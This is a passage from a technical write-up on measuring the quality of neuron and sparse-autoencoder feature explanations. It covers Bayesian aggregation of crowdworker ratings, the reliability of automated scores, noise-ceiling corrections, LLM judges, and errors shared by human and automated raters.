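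Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the answers with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how rare the concept is. If $\pi$ is the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has looked at it, and each worker errs at rate $\eta$, then after $a$ of $m$ workers say yes, the odds that the concept is present are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{2a-m}$$

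With their error rate of 23% and a starting probability of 5%, the results for three workers are:

| Workers who say yes | Simple average | Majority vote | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.66 |

When the concept is this rare, two yeses out of three are more likely to be mistakes than correct ratings, but the majority vote still accepts the concept. Bayesian aggregation cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

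Choosing the images well saved much more, about 13-fold. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 180 images will contain no example of it 84% of the time, and the researchers would then learn almost nothing from the workers' answers. They used SigLIP, a model that links images with text, to estimate where the concept appears, then mostly sampled images where both the estimate and the neuron's activation were far from average. To keep the result unbiased, they weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an image four times as likely to be selected counted a quarter as much.

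Together, the two techniques cut the cost of scoring 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. A similar approach should work for SAE features in language models, since most features are also rare in random text, though the researchers tested only neurons in image models.

In the test, the workers' Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.395. When three of the paper's authors rated samples for the same ten neurons, their kappa was 0.774. Much of the workers' disagreement therefore came from carelessness or inexperience, because ambiguous images should have made the authors disagree too. In the main study, where the explanations were sometimes vague, kappa among workers fell to 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for the other.

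If workers made mistakes independently, with an error rate of 23% on every image, kappa could not exceed $(1 - 2 \times 0.23)^2$, or about 0.29. The actual kappa is 0.395, so the mistakes probably cluster on particular images, where many workers give the same wrong answer. Adding more workers won't correct these mistakes. The error rate also depends on the concepts in the test. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested five neurons with very clear concepts, such as lizards, and estimated the error rate at 13%.

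A small human study can be less accurate than an automated model alone. In the same test, Oikarinen and colleagues found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. They recommend relying on the model when there are fewer than 100 ratings. Between 100 and 1,000 ratings, the best results came from using SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability in Bayes' rule and updating it with the human ratings. Above 1,000, human ratings alone gave the best results.

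### Noise in the automated scores

The formula includes the reliability of both the ratings and the automated score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of automated scores by scoring the same SAE features repeatedly and changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives their figures for Pythia-160M, a small language model.

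| Automated score | New random draw of examples | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores were fairly stable when only the wording of the explanation changed. When the examples changed, a feature's simulation score on one draw of examples did not predict its score on the next. Average scores stayed stable across most conditions, so they did not reveal this problem. For both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

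The reliability of an automated score depends on the type of score, but also on how many passages the test uses and how much the features differ in quality. If these reliabilities applied everywhere, the expected correlation between fuzzing scores and even error-free human ratings would be at most $\sqrt{0.35}$, or 0.59, and the limit for simulation would be close to zero. Yet Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 and 0.60 with human scores.

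Averaging over several draws is often an easy way to make a score more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ten draws would raise the reliability of the fuzzing score from 0.35 to 0.84, but it would not help a score with a true reliability of zero. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation with different draws before interpreting it, and treating a reliability below 0.5 as a warning. They note that this tests whether a score is consistent, not whether it measures interpretability.

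### Models that agree with each other

In the intruder test, strong language models agree with one another more closely than with people. The formula can also show how much of this gap is due to the human scores being noisier.

The version of the paper that Paulo and Belrose presented at ICLR 2026 has human scores for 105 features instead of 56. If we again assume that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.25, the reliability is about 0.85 for a person who answers 15 items per feature and 0.97 for a model that answers 100.

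| Pair | Observed correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ 32B | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| QwQ 32B and human | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and human | 0.76 | 0.84 |

After correction, Claude's ratings match people's about as well as they match the other models'. QwQ's and Llama's ratings still seem slightly closer to Claude's than to people's, but the difference is small enough that it could come from the sample or the assumed spread. These results show little sign that the models share judgments that people would reject.

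The larger study also changed the comparison between automated methods. In the first version, example embedding had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores. After the researchers trained a larger embedding model to handle the highlighting, its correlation rose to 0.78, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.75 for a language model given the intruder test. With 105 features, the 95% interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.65 to 0.82, so these three methods are indistinguishable. Detection still had a much lower correlation, 0.48.

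Some researchers now use language models instead of people as blind raters. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) introduced SAEs whose decoders store far fewer numbers than usual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of 75 features from three SAEs on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The average rating was 3.59 for an ordinary SAE, 3.72 for a moderately compressed one and 2.83 for a heavily compressed one.

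The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.74, with a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.83. The average of their ratings has a reliability of 0.85 by the Spearman-Brown formula. These averaged ratings are reliable enough to support the conclusion that these models find the heavily compressed SAE less coherent. They can't rule out a modest difference between the other two SAEs, because each SAE's average rating has a standard error of 0.19.

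Reliability here means that similar models would give similar ratings, which is not evidence that people would. Both models also saw only each feature's 15 strongest examples, so neither could have noticed a problem at weaker activations. Blinding keeps labels from influencing the ratings, but it doesn't supply the missing examples. A person should have rated at least some of the 75 features, which would take only a few hours.

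### Combining a few human ratings with many automated ones

When the aim is to estimate the average quality of an SAE's features, researchers don't have to choose between people and models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a method called prediction-powered inference. A model scores all $N$ features and people rate a random sample of $n$. The researchers take the model's overall average and correct it by the average difference between human and automated scores in that sample. With the best weighting, the result is as precise as this number of human ratings:

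$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2(1 - n/N)}$$

If human and automated scores have a correlation of 0.83, an estimate that combines 100 human ratings with 10,000 automated scores is as precise as one from about 314 human ratings alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent is about 133. The paper advises against using an automated judge if the squared correlation is below 0.2, a correlation of about 0.45. It also advises researchers to tune the judge on separate data, because tuning it on the rated sample would make its scores appear to match human ratings better than they do.

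This formula uses the observed correlation, uncorrected for noise, so inconsistent raters make the method less efficient even if the automated score is excellent. The method corrects only the average, so it can't make any individual feature's score more accurate.

### Errors that people and models share

An automated score can agree with people better than they agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of 140 speech samples in a second language. Their average was almost free of noise, but one person's ratings correlated with it at only 0.62. A scorer that exceeds 0.62 is a better substitute for the panel than a single rater is, but it could still fall far short of the theoretical maximum of about 0.99.

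Even an automated score that agreed with the raters as much as possible would only reproduce the panel's opinion. The noise ceiling limits how much agreement a study can measure, but it doesn't show whether the raters are right. If people and models see only passages about coffee, for instance, they can all misread the "coff" feature in the same way, and their agreement can be mistaken for reliability.

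Suppose that 50% of the variance in ratings comes from how well an interpretation fits all of a feature's activations, 30% from mistakes that all raters share, and 20% from random error, with the three unrelated to each other.

| | Correlation with one person's ratings | Correlation with the actual fit |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| A score that reproduces the shared mistakes | 0.89 | 0.79 |
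| A score that measures only the actual fit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The score with the shared mistakes agrees with people more than they agree with each other, and it reaches the noise ceiling of 0.89. The accurate score agrees with people less than a second human rater does, so a researcher who chose between the two scores by their agreement with people would pick the wrong one. This is a good reason to check scores against something other than opinions, such as how a feature responds to new sentences.

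Shared errors can also enter through the design of a study. In the crowdsourced comparison, the highest-scoring method for explaining neurons was Linear Explanations, in a version that used SigLIP to find its explanations. For one of the two networks, the results depended heavily on whether SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule:

| Starting probability | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect (a rival method) | Ratio |
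|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every image | 0.102 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| SigLIP's estimate | 0.245 | 0.157 | 1.6 |

With SigLIP's estimates, the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect grew from 9% to 56%. The lead was statistically significant in both networks with the estimates and in neither without them. If the estimates only reduced the noise in the workers' answers, both methods' scores should have risen by roughly the same proportion. Some of the growth could be chance, since the scores have standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.02. But an explanation that SigLIP helped to choose will also tend to score well when SigLIP helps to decide which images contain the concept.
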